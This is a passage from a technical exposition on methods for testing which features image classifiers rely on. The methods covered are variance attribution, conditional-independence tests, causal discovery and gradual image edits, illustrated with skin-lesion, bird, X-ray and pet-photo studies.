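3. For each direction, rank the properties by their weight in the combination. Credit the first with all the variance it explains, the second with whatever it adds, and so on.

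The shares and the unexplained part add up to 1. The data don't determine how to divide variance that two properties both explain, so the third step assigns it by convention to the property with the larger weight. Suppose colour variance alone explains 40% of the variance along a direction, asymmetry alone explains 30%, and both together explain 45%. If colour variance has the larger weight, it gets 40% and asymmetry gets 5%. In the opposite order, asymmetry would get 30% and colour variance 15%. Favouring the stronger property reduces false alarms, but it can understate a weaker property that the network uses.

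Rane and colleagues checked the results against simulated pictures, where they could set each property and observe the effect. They defined the true importance of a property z as

Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H),

the share of the variance in the activations H that comes from setting z to its different values. Of 100 properties, 15 influenced the pictures, and many of the rest were merely correlated with those 15. The median error across 90 networks was 0.34 in one internal layer and 0.22 in the next, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 complete disagreement. The best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output itself, an ordinary regression method did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). An error of 0.22 still means that 22% of the importance went to the wrong properties.

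Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on skin lesions. They inserted an artificial microscope-lens mark into 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures and trained a classifier on each version. At the output, the share of importance that ICON gave the mark rose from about 0% to 43%. In a harder test, they used a classifier that had never seen the mark in training. Even when the mark was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test pictures, ICON gave it less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. A linear probe, which only measures whether the mark can be predicted from the activations, gave it up to 12%.

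ICON partly addresses the problem of unlearned properties, because it can show that a property has almost no share in the late layers. The same experiment shows why examining one layer is not enough. The classifier trained without the mark still encoded it in its early layers, because it was in the picture, and filtered it out in later layers. Finding a direction for the mark in an early layer would therefore have given no reason to conclude that the classifier relied on the mark.

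ICON assumes that the layer encodes properties linearly, and it cannot identify a property that nobody has measured. Because it is also observational, Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with separate tests, as they did for a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. ICON indicated that the network was mostly using the participants' sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

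### What only an internal edit can reveal

If two networks give the same score to every possible picture, no edit of a picture can distinguish them. But one might calculate a lesion's border index from separate units for area and border length, while the other recognises a set of typical outlines. Ablating the area unit would disrupt only the first network, because the second has no such unit. This difference matters to someone who wants to repair the network or predict where it will fail. It is irrelevant to a clinic that wants to know whether the scores depend on border shape, because the answer depends on the whole function from pictures to scores, which is the same for both networks.

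In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) trace such mechanisms by editing the weights that connect units. They start at the output for one class, remove or weaken the connections from each unit in the layer before it, and test whether the output changes by more than chance would explain. They keep the units whose removal lowers the output and repeat the procedure one layer further back. This gives a graph of the units that the class depends on. When they varied how much they weakened the connections, 98% to 100% of the units appeared in the graph every time. This shows that the graph is stable, but someone still has to work out what each unit represents.

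Researchers can repair defects in generated pictures without knowing exactly which property of the pixels each unit computes. Bau and colleagues looked through the pictures that most activated each unit in a generator and picked out 20 units associated with visible defects, which took about ten minutes. After they ablated these units, people preferred the new picture to the original 72% of the time, compared with 50% when they ablated 20 random units. The researchers could see in the finished pictures that the defects were gone.

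## Testing whether a feature is used without changing it

The classifier for the 200 invented lesions ignores asymmetry, yet it calls 77% of the asymmetric lesions melanoma and only 28% of the symmetric ones. This difference disappears among lesions with the same diagnosis. On average, 90 of the 100 melanomas are asymmetric, and the classifier correctly identifies 81 of those 90 and 9 of the 10 symmetric ones, which is 90% of each group. It mistakes 20% of the nevi for melanoma in each group (4 of 20 asymmetric and 16 of 80 symmetric). Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis therefore correctly shows that the classifier ignores asymmetry, without anyone having to choose how to edit the images.

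Reimers and colleagues built a general method on this idea in 2020:

1. Calculate the feature for many pictures, and record the classifier's output for each.
2. Sort the pictures by their true label.
3. Test whether the feature and the output still vary together among pictures with the same label. If they do, conclude that the classifier uses the feature.

Statisticians call a link that remains in the third step a conditional dependence. The method needs no access to the classifier's weights, and the feature doesn't have to match a unit or a region. The result applies to the classifier as a whole, whereas the gradual edits in the next section test whether the classifier uses the feature for one picture.

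### From a causal graph to a statistical test

The justification comes from a graph of how a classifier learns and makes a prediction. An arrow from A to B means that the process producing B takes A as an input. The true label comes first, because a lesion's diagnosis affects what a photograph of it shows. Three chains of arrows start there:

- label → training set → weights → output
- label → X̄ → output, where X̄ stands for all features of the new picture that are independent of X
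- label → X, the feature of interest

The open question is whether another arrow leads from X to the output.

To test whether a classifier uses a feature, Reimers and colleagues apply a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two variables are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The output cannot cause the feature, because the picture exists before the classifier sees it. The only common cause in the causal graph is the label, and comparing pictures with the same label removes its influence. If a dependence remains, the feature must cause the output. The test doesn't require knowing the picture's other features, X̄, which nobody could list in full.

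Independence implies that the classifier does not use the feature only if we also assume faithfulness, which means that every causal link produces a dependence. *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2019), the first version of the method, notes that this assumption can fail in simple cases. Suppose a classifier outputs "melanoma" if a lesion is asymmetric or has many colours, but not both. If half of the lesions with each diagnosis have many colours, regardless of their shape, the classifier calls 50% of the asymmetric lesions melanoma and 50% of the symmetric ones. The test would find no dependence on symmetry, although changing the symmetry of any lesion would reverse the output.

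In their 2019 paper, Reimers and colleagues tried the method on two multi-pixel features, the mean and the standard deviation of an 8 by 8 grid of numbers. The numbers were random noise of strength α added to an offset β, and the task was to estimate α from the grid. The p-values below come from 10,000 grids. A p-value is the probability of seeing a dependence at least as strong as the one measured if there were really none. The researchers treated p-values below 0.01 as evidence that the feature was used.

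| Estimator | p-value for the mean | p-value for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| the formula for the standard deviation | 0.514 | 0.001 |
| a neural network | 0.458 | 0.009 |
| a weighted sum of the 64 numbers | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| an oracle that outputs the true α | 0.059 | 0.073 |

These results are correct where the answer is known. The formula uses the standard deviation by definition, and a weighted sum can't compute the standard deviation. The oracle doesn't look at the grid, so it uses neither feature. But a network that calculated α perfectly from the grid would give the same outputs as the oracle, so the test would find that it used nothing either. The test can detect the use of a feature only if the output varies among pictures with the same label. It therefore works better with scores than with final decisions, and with imperfect classifiers than with perfect ones.

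### Measuring dependence

The result also depends on how one measures dependence. The studies of everyday photographs, birds and skin lesions used four tests:

- Partial correlation subtracts the average for each label from both the feature and the output, then measures how well a straight line predicts one remainder from the other. It misses relationships that rise and then fall.
- FCIT, the fast conditional independence test, checks whether decision trees can predict one variable from the other. It detects curved relationships but has known failure cases. (Its inventors are Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, who also proposed defining visual features by their effects.)
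- HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, in effect checks whether pictures with similar feature values also have similar outputs. It can detect any form of dependence, but its results vary with the scale on which one measures similarity.
- RCOT, the randomized conditional correlation test, looks for correlations between random non-linear functions of the variables. It is a fast approximation to a test of the same family as HSIC.

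Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence is reliable for every kind of data, so in practice these tests can produce false alarms.

### Boxes, everyday objects and sparrows

In the box-and-cross experiment, all seven patterns correlate almost perfectly with the output across the test images. When Reimers and colleagues used partial correlation to hold the class fixed, only the pattern that matches the network's weights was still significantly correlated with the output. Its p-value rounds to 0.000, while those for the other six ranged from 0.384 to 0.980. Within a class, the images differ only in random noise, which is independent for each pixel, and the output varies with the noise in the pixels the network uses.

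For a realistic test, they used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They used RCOT, with a strict threshold of 0.001, to examine ML-GCN and SRN, two classifiers that recognise 80 kinds of object. The table shows the number of kinds for which each feature was relevant.

| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| area, as a fraction of the picture | 73 | 69 |
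| left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

Larger objects are plausibly easier to recognise. The seven exceptions for ML-GCN were sheep, elephants, bears, giraffes, kites, toasters and hairdryers. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise toasters and hairdryers from their surroundings, because they are rare in the data. But rarity also makes an effect of area harder to detect, because the area of an absent object is always zero. Toasters and hairdryers each appeared in fewer than 75 pictures, compared with an average of 1,267 for all objects.

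More surprisingly, left-right position passed the test for one object, the computer mouse, even though ML-GCN's training included randomly mirrored pictures, which should have made left and right equivalent. With 80 tests at a threshold of 0.001, this is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps photographs with the mouse on the left tend to show desks from a different angle, and the network responds to the angle. Then the mouse's position would pass the test without having any effect of its own.

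In the sparrow experiment, Reimers and colleagues tested whether a classifier for two similar species used the area or colour of the yellow patches near the bill and the white markings on the throat. None of the four tests found a significant effect, with p-values between 0.330 and 0.446. They concluded that the classifier does not use these features and found this unsurprising, since networks often rely on features that mean nothing to people.

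However, with only 120 pictures, even a simple partial correlation test with the usual threshold of 0.05 would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 40% of the time. More pictures would not solve a second problem. If one species has the yellow patches and the other doesn't, their presence is the same for every bird with the same label, so the test would miss a classifier that relied entirely on their presence. It could detect only a response to differences in the size or shade of the patches within a species.

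### Twenty-three outputs of skin-lesion classifiers

In 2021, Reimers and colleagues applied the method to the features of the ABCD rule. They tested 23 outputs from two families of classifiers. The first family follows a prize-winning 2018 design by Perez and colleagues and gives nine scores for melanoma and six for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The second is a smaller version of the design by Gessert and colleagues that won an international competition in 2019, and gives one score for each of eight diagnoses. Reimers and colleagues report in the supplement that the Perez networks rank a random melanoma above a random other lesion 85% to 89% of the time, and the Gessert version does so 80% of the time.

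They applied partial correlation, FCIT and HSIC to each output with a threshold of 0.01, and counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests found a dependence. They ran most tests on HAM10000 images. For the coloured patches, they used 10,000 other images, over 9,000 of them from the SONIC study of children.

To check for false alarms, they included four features that should hardly matter:

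- the angle at which the lesion lies in the picture
- the lesion's overlap with its mirror image across a randomly chosen axis, multiplied by the overlap across the perpendicular axis
- the picture's number in the archive
- the digit that a program for reading handwriting sees in the lesion's outline

The counts below come from the study's tables of individual test results.

| Feature | Perez, melanoma (9) | Perez, seborrheic keratosis (6) | Gessert (8) | All (23) |
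|---|---|---|---|---|
| angle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| random-axis symmetry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| archive number | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| handwritten digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| border index | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
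| coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

The study's text differs from its tables in a few places. The text gives 2 false alarms in 92 cases, but the tables show 3. It reports asymmetry and border for seborrheic keratosis as 0 of 9, although there are only 6 such outputs. It also counts two more uses of dermoscopic structures than the tables show. These discrepancies don't change the main findings.

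Three false alarms in 92 is a low rate, partly because of the majority vote. Partial correlation alone produced 1 false alarm, FCIT 4 and HSIC 12, although a threshold of 0.01 should give about one per test. The archive number may not be a false alarm, because pictures from the same source have consecutive numbers and may share a camera or lighting.

The result for random-axis symmetry is harder to interpret because this feature should contain some information about asymmetry. An irregular lesion usually overlaps its mirror image less than a round one does, whatever the axis. All three tests linked asymmetry to all nine melanoma outputs of the Perez networks, but by majority vote they classed random-axis symmetry as irrelevant to those same outputs. Random-axis symmetry therefore looks more like a noisy feature whose use the tests mostly failed to detect than a meaningless control.

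The "9 of 9" for asymmetry and border is also weaker evidence than it seems. The nine outputs come from three network designs and otherwise differ only in how many altered copies of a picture the program scores and how it combines the scores. All eight Gessert outputs come from one group of networks. The ticks also don't show how strong an effect is, and with 10,000 pictures even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

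For dermoscopic structures, HSIC found a dependence for 20 of the 23 outputs, but partial correlation found one for only 4. Reimers and colleagues suggest that a lesion with many different structures is harder to classify but not more likely to receive any particular diagnosis, which would produce a nonlinear dependence that partial correlation would miss. HSIC's frequent false alarms are another possible reason for the difference, though its false alarm rate was far below 20 in 23.

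The study tested only the number of colours, which a few specks can change, so the rare use of this feature is weak evidence that the networks attend to shape rather than colour. In his thesis, Reimers reports that many of the classifiers use colour when the measure includes saturation and brightness. A negative result therefore applies only to the formula the experimenter chose.

Reimers later used conditional dependence in training to discourage a network from relying on incidental properties such as the patches. He adds a penalty if the output depends on the unwanted property among examples with the same label. Earlier methods penalised any dependence, even in a perfect classifier. If all the patches appear next to benign lesions, for example, correct diagnoses will also be related to the patches.

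### Opposite results for symmetry

The 2020 paper had already tested whether a classifier of the Perez design used symmetry, and it found the reverse.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | validation set of the ISIC 2017 challenge | HAM10000 (10,015 pictures) |
| Symmetry score | an existing program | own calculation from the lesion masks |
| Test | RCOT, threshold 0.05 | two of three tests, threshold 0.01 |
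| Relevant to melanoma? | no (p = 0.632) | yes, for 9 of 9 outputs |
| Relevant to seborrheic keratosis? | yes (p = 0.022) | no, for 6 of 6 outputs |

Part of the conflict comes from the thresholds. The p-value of 0.022 for seborrheic keratosis would not have been significant under the threshold used in 2021. Even if the classifier uses symmetry for neither diagnosis, two tests with a threshold of 0.05 produce at least one false alarm about 10% of the time.

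Sample size is a likely explanation for the different melanoma results, which may not conflict. The 2020 paper names HAM10000 as the dataset but then says the test used the ISIC 2017 validation set, and it does not give the number of pictures. Validation sets are usually a small part of the available data, and an effect that is detectable in 10,015 pictures can easily go undetected in a small sample.

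The scoring could also have contributed. Both studies counted axes of symmetry, but they used different programs, and a slightly different overlap threshold would change many lesions' scores. The networks also differed, since the 2021 study trained its own.

The 2021 results may also partly reflect confounding. HAM10000 contains seven diagnoses, so controlling only for whether a lesion is a melanoma leaves a non-melanoma group that mixes nevi with keratoses and several other conditions. These conditions may differ both in symmetry and in the melanoma scores they receive, so symmetry could be correlated with the score even if the classifier did not use it. Ruling this out requires comparing lesions with the same diagnosis.

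On balance, the 2021 result for melanoma is more credible because it is based on more pictures and three tests that agree. But the 2021 paper does not discuss the earlier finding, and nobody can tell from the published numbers which difference between the studies caused the conflicting results. Running both sets of tests on the same network and the same pictures would settle the question.

### When the label is not the only common cause

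The main objection to the method concerns its assumption that the other features, X̄, are independent of X, the feature under test. The 2019 paper requires them to be independent of X among pictures with the same label. The 2020 paper says only "independent", which cannot be quite right, because the label influences both X and X̄ and so makes them vary together. Either way, the graph links X and X̄ only through the label. The artificial experiments satisfy this condition by design. In the grids, for example, the mean and the standard deviation are independent once α is fixed.

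Reimers and colleagues conceded in 2021 that real features are rarely like this. Suppose a model's output is the lesion's area, and a collection contains eight nevi. Four are square, and four are rectangles four times as long as they are wide.

| Area | Border length of the square | Border length of the rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 100 |
| 900 | 120 | 150 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 200 |
| 2,500 | 200 | 250 |

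All eight lesions have the same label, so holding the label fixed changes nothing. Border length accounts for 87% of the variance in the output, which is significant even with eight lesions. Someone using the method would conclude that the model uses border length, although its output depends only on area. The error comes from the graph rather than from Reichenbach's principle, because the graph leaves out lesion size, which affects both area and border length.

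*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for networks that judge from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. It examined eight features on 194 pictures using three tests: RCOT, a conditional version of HSIC, and a test that estimates how much information two variables share. One feature that passed was the diameter of the cauliflower's head, which farmers use to decide when to harvest. But leaves hide the head in the photographs, and the diameter measurements came from the field.

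Penzel and colleagues infer that the network has learned to estimate the diameter from what it can see. They may be right, but the network could equally be responding to some aspect of the leaves that changes as the head grows. The test shows that the output contains information about the diameter beyond what the label provides. Whether that counts as "using" the diameter depends partly on how the word is defined, but the test does not show what the network would output if the head were larger and the leaves looked the same.

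The patient's age raises the same question. Reimers and colleagues point out that a classifier could estimate age from signs such as body hair. However, nevi may look different in older people, and then even a classifier that examined only the nevus would produce outputs related to age. The patches are a stronger case because they are in the picture, but nearly all the pictures used to test them came from children in SONIC and the rest from elsewhere, so a picture's source could affect both whether it contains patches and its score.

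The cauliflower study also compared the original network with an adjusted version, in which a second program reverses predictions that appear unreliable. The date of the photograph was relevant to the original network but not to the adjusted one, and Penzel and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reduced a bias. Their plots support a reduction, but the adjusted version still gives higher scores on later dates. With 194 pictures, a link that has weakened but still exists can fall below the threshold. Brightness was relevant to both versions and is strongly related to date, because the weather differed between days.

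### Redefining the feature or holding more of them fixed

One way to answer the objection is to remove the unwanted information from the feature. For the eight nevi, replacing border length with the border index works. All four squares have the same index, and so do all four rectangles, so the index accounts for none of the variance in the output.

But a formula that ignores size can still give values that correlate with size in a particular collection. If the collection contained only the two smaller squares and the two larger rectangles, the index would account for 79% of the variance in an output that depends only on area. Real lesions may well become more irregular as they grow. The same problem affects another proposal in Reimers's thesis, separating a picture's mean from each value's difference from the mean. By definition, the differences do not depend on the mean, but brighter photographs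 could still have more contrast.

The other obvious remedy is to hold more features fixed. Among nevi with an area of 900, the border length is 120 or 150 and the output is always 900, so border length has no effect. This gives the right answer, but the experimenter has to think of area first. The original method was appealing because nobody needed to identify the other features.

Holding many features fixed also leaves few lesions to compare. Ten yes-or-no properties divide the 10,015 lesions of HAM10000 into as many as 1,024 groups, with fewer than ten lesions in each on average. Fixing both area and border index also fixes border length, so its effect cannot be tested.

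### Causal discovery with hidden causes

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, allow for common causes that nobody has measured. They start with a list of named features for each picture, such as a bird's wing shape and wing pattern, and add the classifier's output. An existing algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference) first links every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent once some of the others are fixed, then uses the pattern of dependences to work out the direction of the links that remain. The researchers tell it in advance that the output cannot cause a feature. A feature can end up with one of four relationships to the output:

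| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → output | the feature is a cause of the output |
| feature ↔ output | a hidden common cause connects them |
| feature ∘→ output | the feature is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |
| no link | they are independent once some of the other features are fixed |

A simulation shows how FCI can detect a cause missing from the list of features. The pictures contain bars, circles and rectangles, and a simulated person is more likely to respond if there is a vertical bar or a circle. Circles and horizontal bars both make rectangles more likely. Sani and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 pictures to predict the response. Its predictions were right 81% of the time, about the best possible because the response is partly random. They then gave FCI the features without the circle. Rectangles were related to the network's output, but FCI correctly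 attributed this to a hidden cause.

Among pictures that all have a vertical bar, or all lack one, the presence of a horizontal bar is unrelated to the output. If rectangles affected the output, the two would be related, because horizontal bars make rectangles more likely. But among those pictures that also contain a rectangle, the two are somewhat related, because a rectangle without a horizontal bar is slightly more likely to come with a circle, and the circle affects the output. Together, these results indicate that rectangles and the output have a hidden common cause.

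However, the difference is very small. With the simulation's probabilities, a circle is present in 55% of pictures with a rectangle but no horizontal bar, and in 53% of pictures with both. Samples of 5,000 pictures would often fail to show the difference, so the example illustrates the test's logic better than its reliability.

Sani and colleagues also applied FCI to two real classifiers. The first sorts photographs of birds into nine groups, such as sparrows, with 87% accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of a set of 3,538 photographs with 26 features each. FCI most often identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. Two heat-map methods highlighted the bird but could not separate wing shape from wing pattern.

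The second classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Across 100 resamples of 239 X-rays, three of seven findings from radiologists' reports were stable causes or possible causes of its output: effusion (fluid around the lung), infiltration and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant. But they chose the X-rays without pneumonia from those with no reported findings, so every finding occurred only in pneumonia cases. A network that recognised pneumonia in some other way would also give outputs related to the findings. FCI allows for this by marking a link as "possible", but the stability figures count definite and possible causes together.

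Multi-pixel features don't easily meet FCI's requirements. The list of features must not contain variables that determine one another, so it can't include area, border length and border index together. FCI also relies on faithfulness, and it runs many tests of conditional independence, each of which can go wrong. If the data can't rule out hidden causes, FCI may label every feature a "possible cause".

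Sani and colleagues could not check their conclusions because nobody knows which features a real network uses. They suggest checking them with realistic altered images, such as an X-ray to which a program has added an effusion and only the other changes the effusion would cause.

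## Changing a feature by editing the image

Adding an effusion to an X-ray, as Sani and colleagues suggest, would test the pneumonia classifier directly. Because the experimenter decides which X-rays get the effusion, a hidden common cause cannot explain a change in the classifier's score. But someone has to decide what the edited X-ray looks like, so the edit is again ambiguous.

Penzel and Denzler distinguish three ways to obtain changed images in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, the final version of the paper in which they criticised edits of neurons. One can take new photographs, for example after turning an object in front of the camera, edit an image by hand, for example by pasting in an object, or use a generative model to produce or edit the image.

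New photographs contain no traces of editing, but nobody can photograph the same lesion with a different shape. A hand-built edit makes the change its designer specified, though each new property needs a new design. Users can ask a generative model for any change they can describe, such as "make this lesion asymmetric", but many edits would fit that description, and they don't know why the model produced one rather than another.

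### The causal concept effect

In the study in which TCAV gave a misleading score for the colour of bars, Goyal and colleagues also defined the quantity they wanted instead. The causal concept effect of a feature C on a classifier f is

E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here C is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent, f(I) is the classifier's output for picture I, and E_g is the average over the pictures that a process g produces. The process could be an image editor or a program that draws bars.

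The subscript g matters a great deal for multi-pixel features. Edits A and B of the disc are different processes, which is why the same loss of symmetry lowered the border-length model's output under one and raised it under the other. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a concept without changing the others. They mention that this might fail for mutually exclusive concepts, and it might also fail for features that share pixels.

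They could calculate the true effect when they controlled how the pictures were made. In one test, they drew bars and then redrew each one in the other colour. In another, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and position, so there was only one way to add it. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are hard to tell apart. With easier pairs, the classifiers learned to ignore the object.

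For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into a picture. Both networks also receive the picture's class and the feature's value. One estimate decodes a random list twice, once with the feature and once without, and subtracts the classifier's outputs. The other encodes a real picture, decodes it with the feature's value flipped, and compares the result with the original.

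| Pictures, and how often the feature occurs in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Difference without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bars, red in 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| bars, red in 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| bars, red in 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| rooms, object in 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| rooms, object in 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
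| rooms, object in 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The last column is the average output for pictures with the feature minus the average for pictures without it. This difference is always too high. The decoder-only estimate was off by at most 0.07, while the estimate that starts from real pictures was off by as much as 0.35. The latter may be less accurate because it compares an original picture with a decoded one, so anything else the autoencoder changes also affects the estimate.

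These pictures are simple, and the feature was a colour or a pasted object. For photographs of faces, Goyal and colleagues did not know the true effect of blonde hair on a classifier of men and women, so they compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, another generative model, and found similar values. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a known effect, because two models that learned from photographs can make the same mistakes. Goyal and colleagues point out that a generator may pick up correlations in its training data and also add cars when the user asks for bicycles.

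They suggest two checks for this reason. The first treats the class itself as the feature, which should have a large effect. With coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second uses a meaningless label attached to pictures at random, and the effect was 0.003. Failing either check would show that something is wrong, but passing both doesn't show that the estimate is right.

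### Raising the strength of an edit step by step

The causal concept effect compares a classifier's outputs for two states of a feature, so it can miss changes in the output between those states. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might rate the person as older when the hair turns grey, then as younger again once it is white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. Brown and white hair would then give the same output, so the effect would be zero.

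Their alternative is the property gradient, which they measure as follows:

1. Choose a picture and write an instruction, such as "change the fur color to black".
2. Let an image editor carry out the instruction at increasing strengths.
3. Record the classifier's output for each version of the picture.
4. Calculate the slope of the output at each version, and average the absolute values of the slopes.
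5. Test whether random noise could have produced the result.

The editors in step 2 start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time. At each step, a network estimates the noise twice, once with the instruction c and once without it. The editor then uses

e(without c) + s · (e(with c) − e(without c)),

where s is the strength. At s = 1, this is simply the estimate with the instruction, and larger values exaggerate the difference that the instruction makes. In their main example, Penzel and Denzler raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gives 92 pictures. A second control, which they left fixed, keeps the result close to the original.

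The slope at a picture is half the difference between the outputs for the next picture and the previous one. The first and last pictures have only one neighbour, so the slope there is the whole difference. Suppose the age classifier's output for "old" goes 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 as the hair changes. The slopes are 0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.4. The average of their absolute values is 0.32, while their plain average is 0 because the rise and the fall cancel.

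For the test in step 5, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare the score for the true order with the shuffled scores. A gradual edit usually changes the output gradually, so shuffling makes the jumps larger. For 92 outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is about 0.011 in order and about 0.17 after shuffling. A significant result therefore means that the output follows the order of the edits rather than varying at random. But the output could also follow that order because the editor gradually changed some other property as a side effect, and the test can't detect this.

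### Cats, dogs and the colour of fur

To test the method on a case where they knew what to expect, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on all the pictures, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. The last two networks relied on fur colour, as shown by their accuracy of less than half on test pictures with the opposite combination of animal and colour.

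Penzel and Denzler then darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog. Both biased networks changed their prediction at some point in the sequence, while the unbiased network kept predicting "dog", though the scores hardly reflect this difference.

| Training pictures | Fur colour, one dog | Background, one dog | Fur colour, average for all dark cats in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | 0.0015 |
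| dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |
| light cats and dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | 0.0031 |

For the single dog, the unbiased network's score is only about 10% below the others, probably because the score uses absolute values and so counts movement up and down the same as movement in one direction. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 92 pictures has a score of about 0.011, so the biased networks' scores are what one would expect if their outputs crossed the whole range. The unbiased network's score corresponds to a total movement of about 0.9, but its output for "cat" never reached 0.5, so much of that movement must have been up and down. Comparing the first and last outputs would have separated the three networks better in this case.

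On average over many cats whose fur the editor lightened, the biased networks score two to three times as high as the unbiased one. But someone with only one network to examine could not tell whether a score of 0.0031 is high, because there is no fixed value above which a network counts as biased.

All six scores for the single dog were significant, including the background score of 0.00006, which amounts to a change of about half a percentage point over the whole sequence. An explanation of one picture can also differ greatly from an explanation of the whole classifier. Penzel and Denzler ran three conditional dependence tests on the same networks, and a majority indicated that only the biased networks used the background. For this dog, however, changing the background affected the unbiased network most.

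A second weakness is that the score is a slope per step of the editor's control, and nobody knows how much the fur darkens in one step. Penzel and Denzler found that the same instruction at the same strengths took effect earlier in some pictures than in others. For the model whose output rises by 0.01 per pixel of border length, the score would be 0.01 if the editor lengthened the border by one pixel per step, and 0.02 if it lengthened the border by two. In the earlier gradient notation, the score estimates the size of ∇F·ẋ without dividing by ∇φ·ẋ, the speed at which the feature changes.

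If a feature has a formula, as area and the border index do, one can compute its value for every edited picture and plot the output against that value instead of the step number. This would also show whether the instruction changed the feature at all, but the edits would still be just as ambiguous.

Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and six kinds of heat map predicted whether an edit would change the network's answer. For the heat maps, they measured how much the map differed before and after the edit. On the two biased networks, their score was right 82% to 84% of the time and the heat maps 57% to 68%. On classifiers of skin lesions, their score was right 93% to 96% of the time and the heat maps 73% to 80%. The comparison favours their score, however, because they calculate it from the same outputs that determine whether the answer changes, and anyone who has those outputs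 can check directly whether the answer changed.

### Coloured patches on lesions

Penzel and Denzler used the coloured patches in the SONIC pictures to build an edit by hand. They trained four network designs to distinguish nevi from melanomas, using a biased training set in which half of the nevi had patches next to them and an unbiased set in which none did. They then took ten melanomas that the networks had classified correctly and blended a patch into each picture, varying it from fully transparent to fully opaque. They did this with five different patches for each lesion. The third column of scores is for networks trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

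| Network | Unbiased lesion pictures | Biased lesion pictures | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 0.00062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 0.00129 |

Here the score separates the networks well. For ResNet18, it is almost nine times as high after biased training, and the ratio is larger for the other three designs. In three of the four designs, the biased network on average ended up classifying the melanomas as harmless. The exception, ViT-B/16, also had the lowest score of the four.

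The bias would have been much harder to detect from the networks' accuracy. On test pictures without patches, the biased networks were only two to four percentage points less accurate than the unbiased ones. A clinic could easily accept such a difference without suspecting that a patch can make the network classify a melanoma as a nevus.

The result was clean partly because the patch's opacity has two advantages that a lesion's symmetry lacks. Making the patch more opaque changes nothing outside it, and the experimenters controlled the opacity themselves, so every step was the same size.

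### When the same edit matters for one picture only

Penzel and Denzler also tracked eight network designs as they learned to distinguish young from old faces. After each round of training, the researchers turned the hair grey in a picture of one young person and measured the score. Networks pretrained on ImageNet reacted more strongly to this edit than networks trained from random weights. In some designs, the reaction rose and fell sharply from round to round, even late in training. Two of the networks with the largest swings classified the original picture correctly after every round, so their accuracy on it did not reveal the swings.

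With another young person, the same instruction had almost no effect on any of the networks. Penzel and Denzler suggest that other properties, such as visible make-up, may have outweighed the hair. A null result for one picture therefore shows only that hair colour matters little for that face, and the network may still use it for others.

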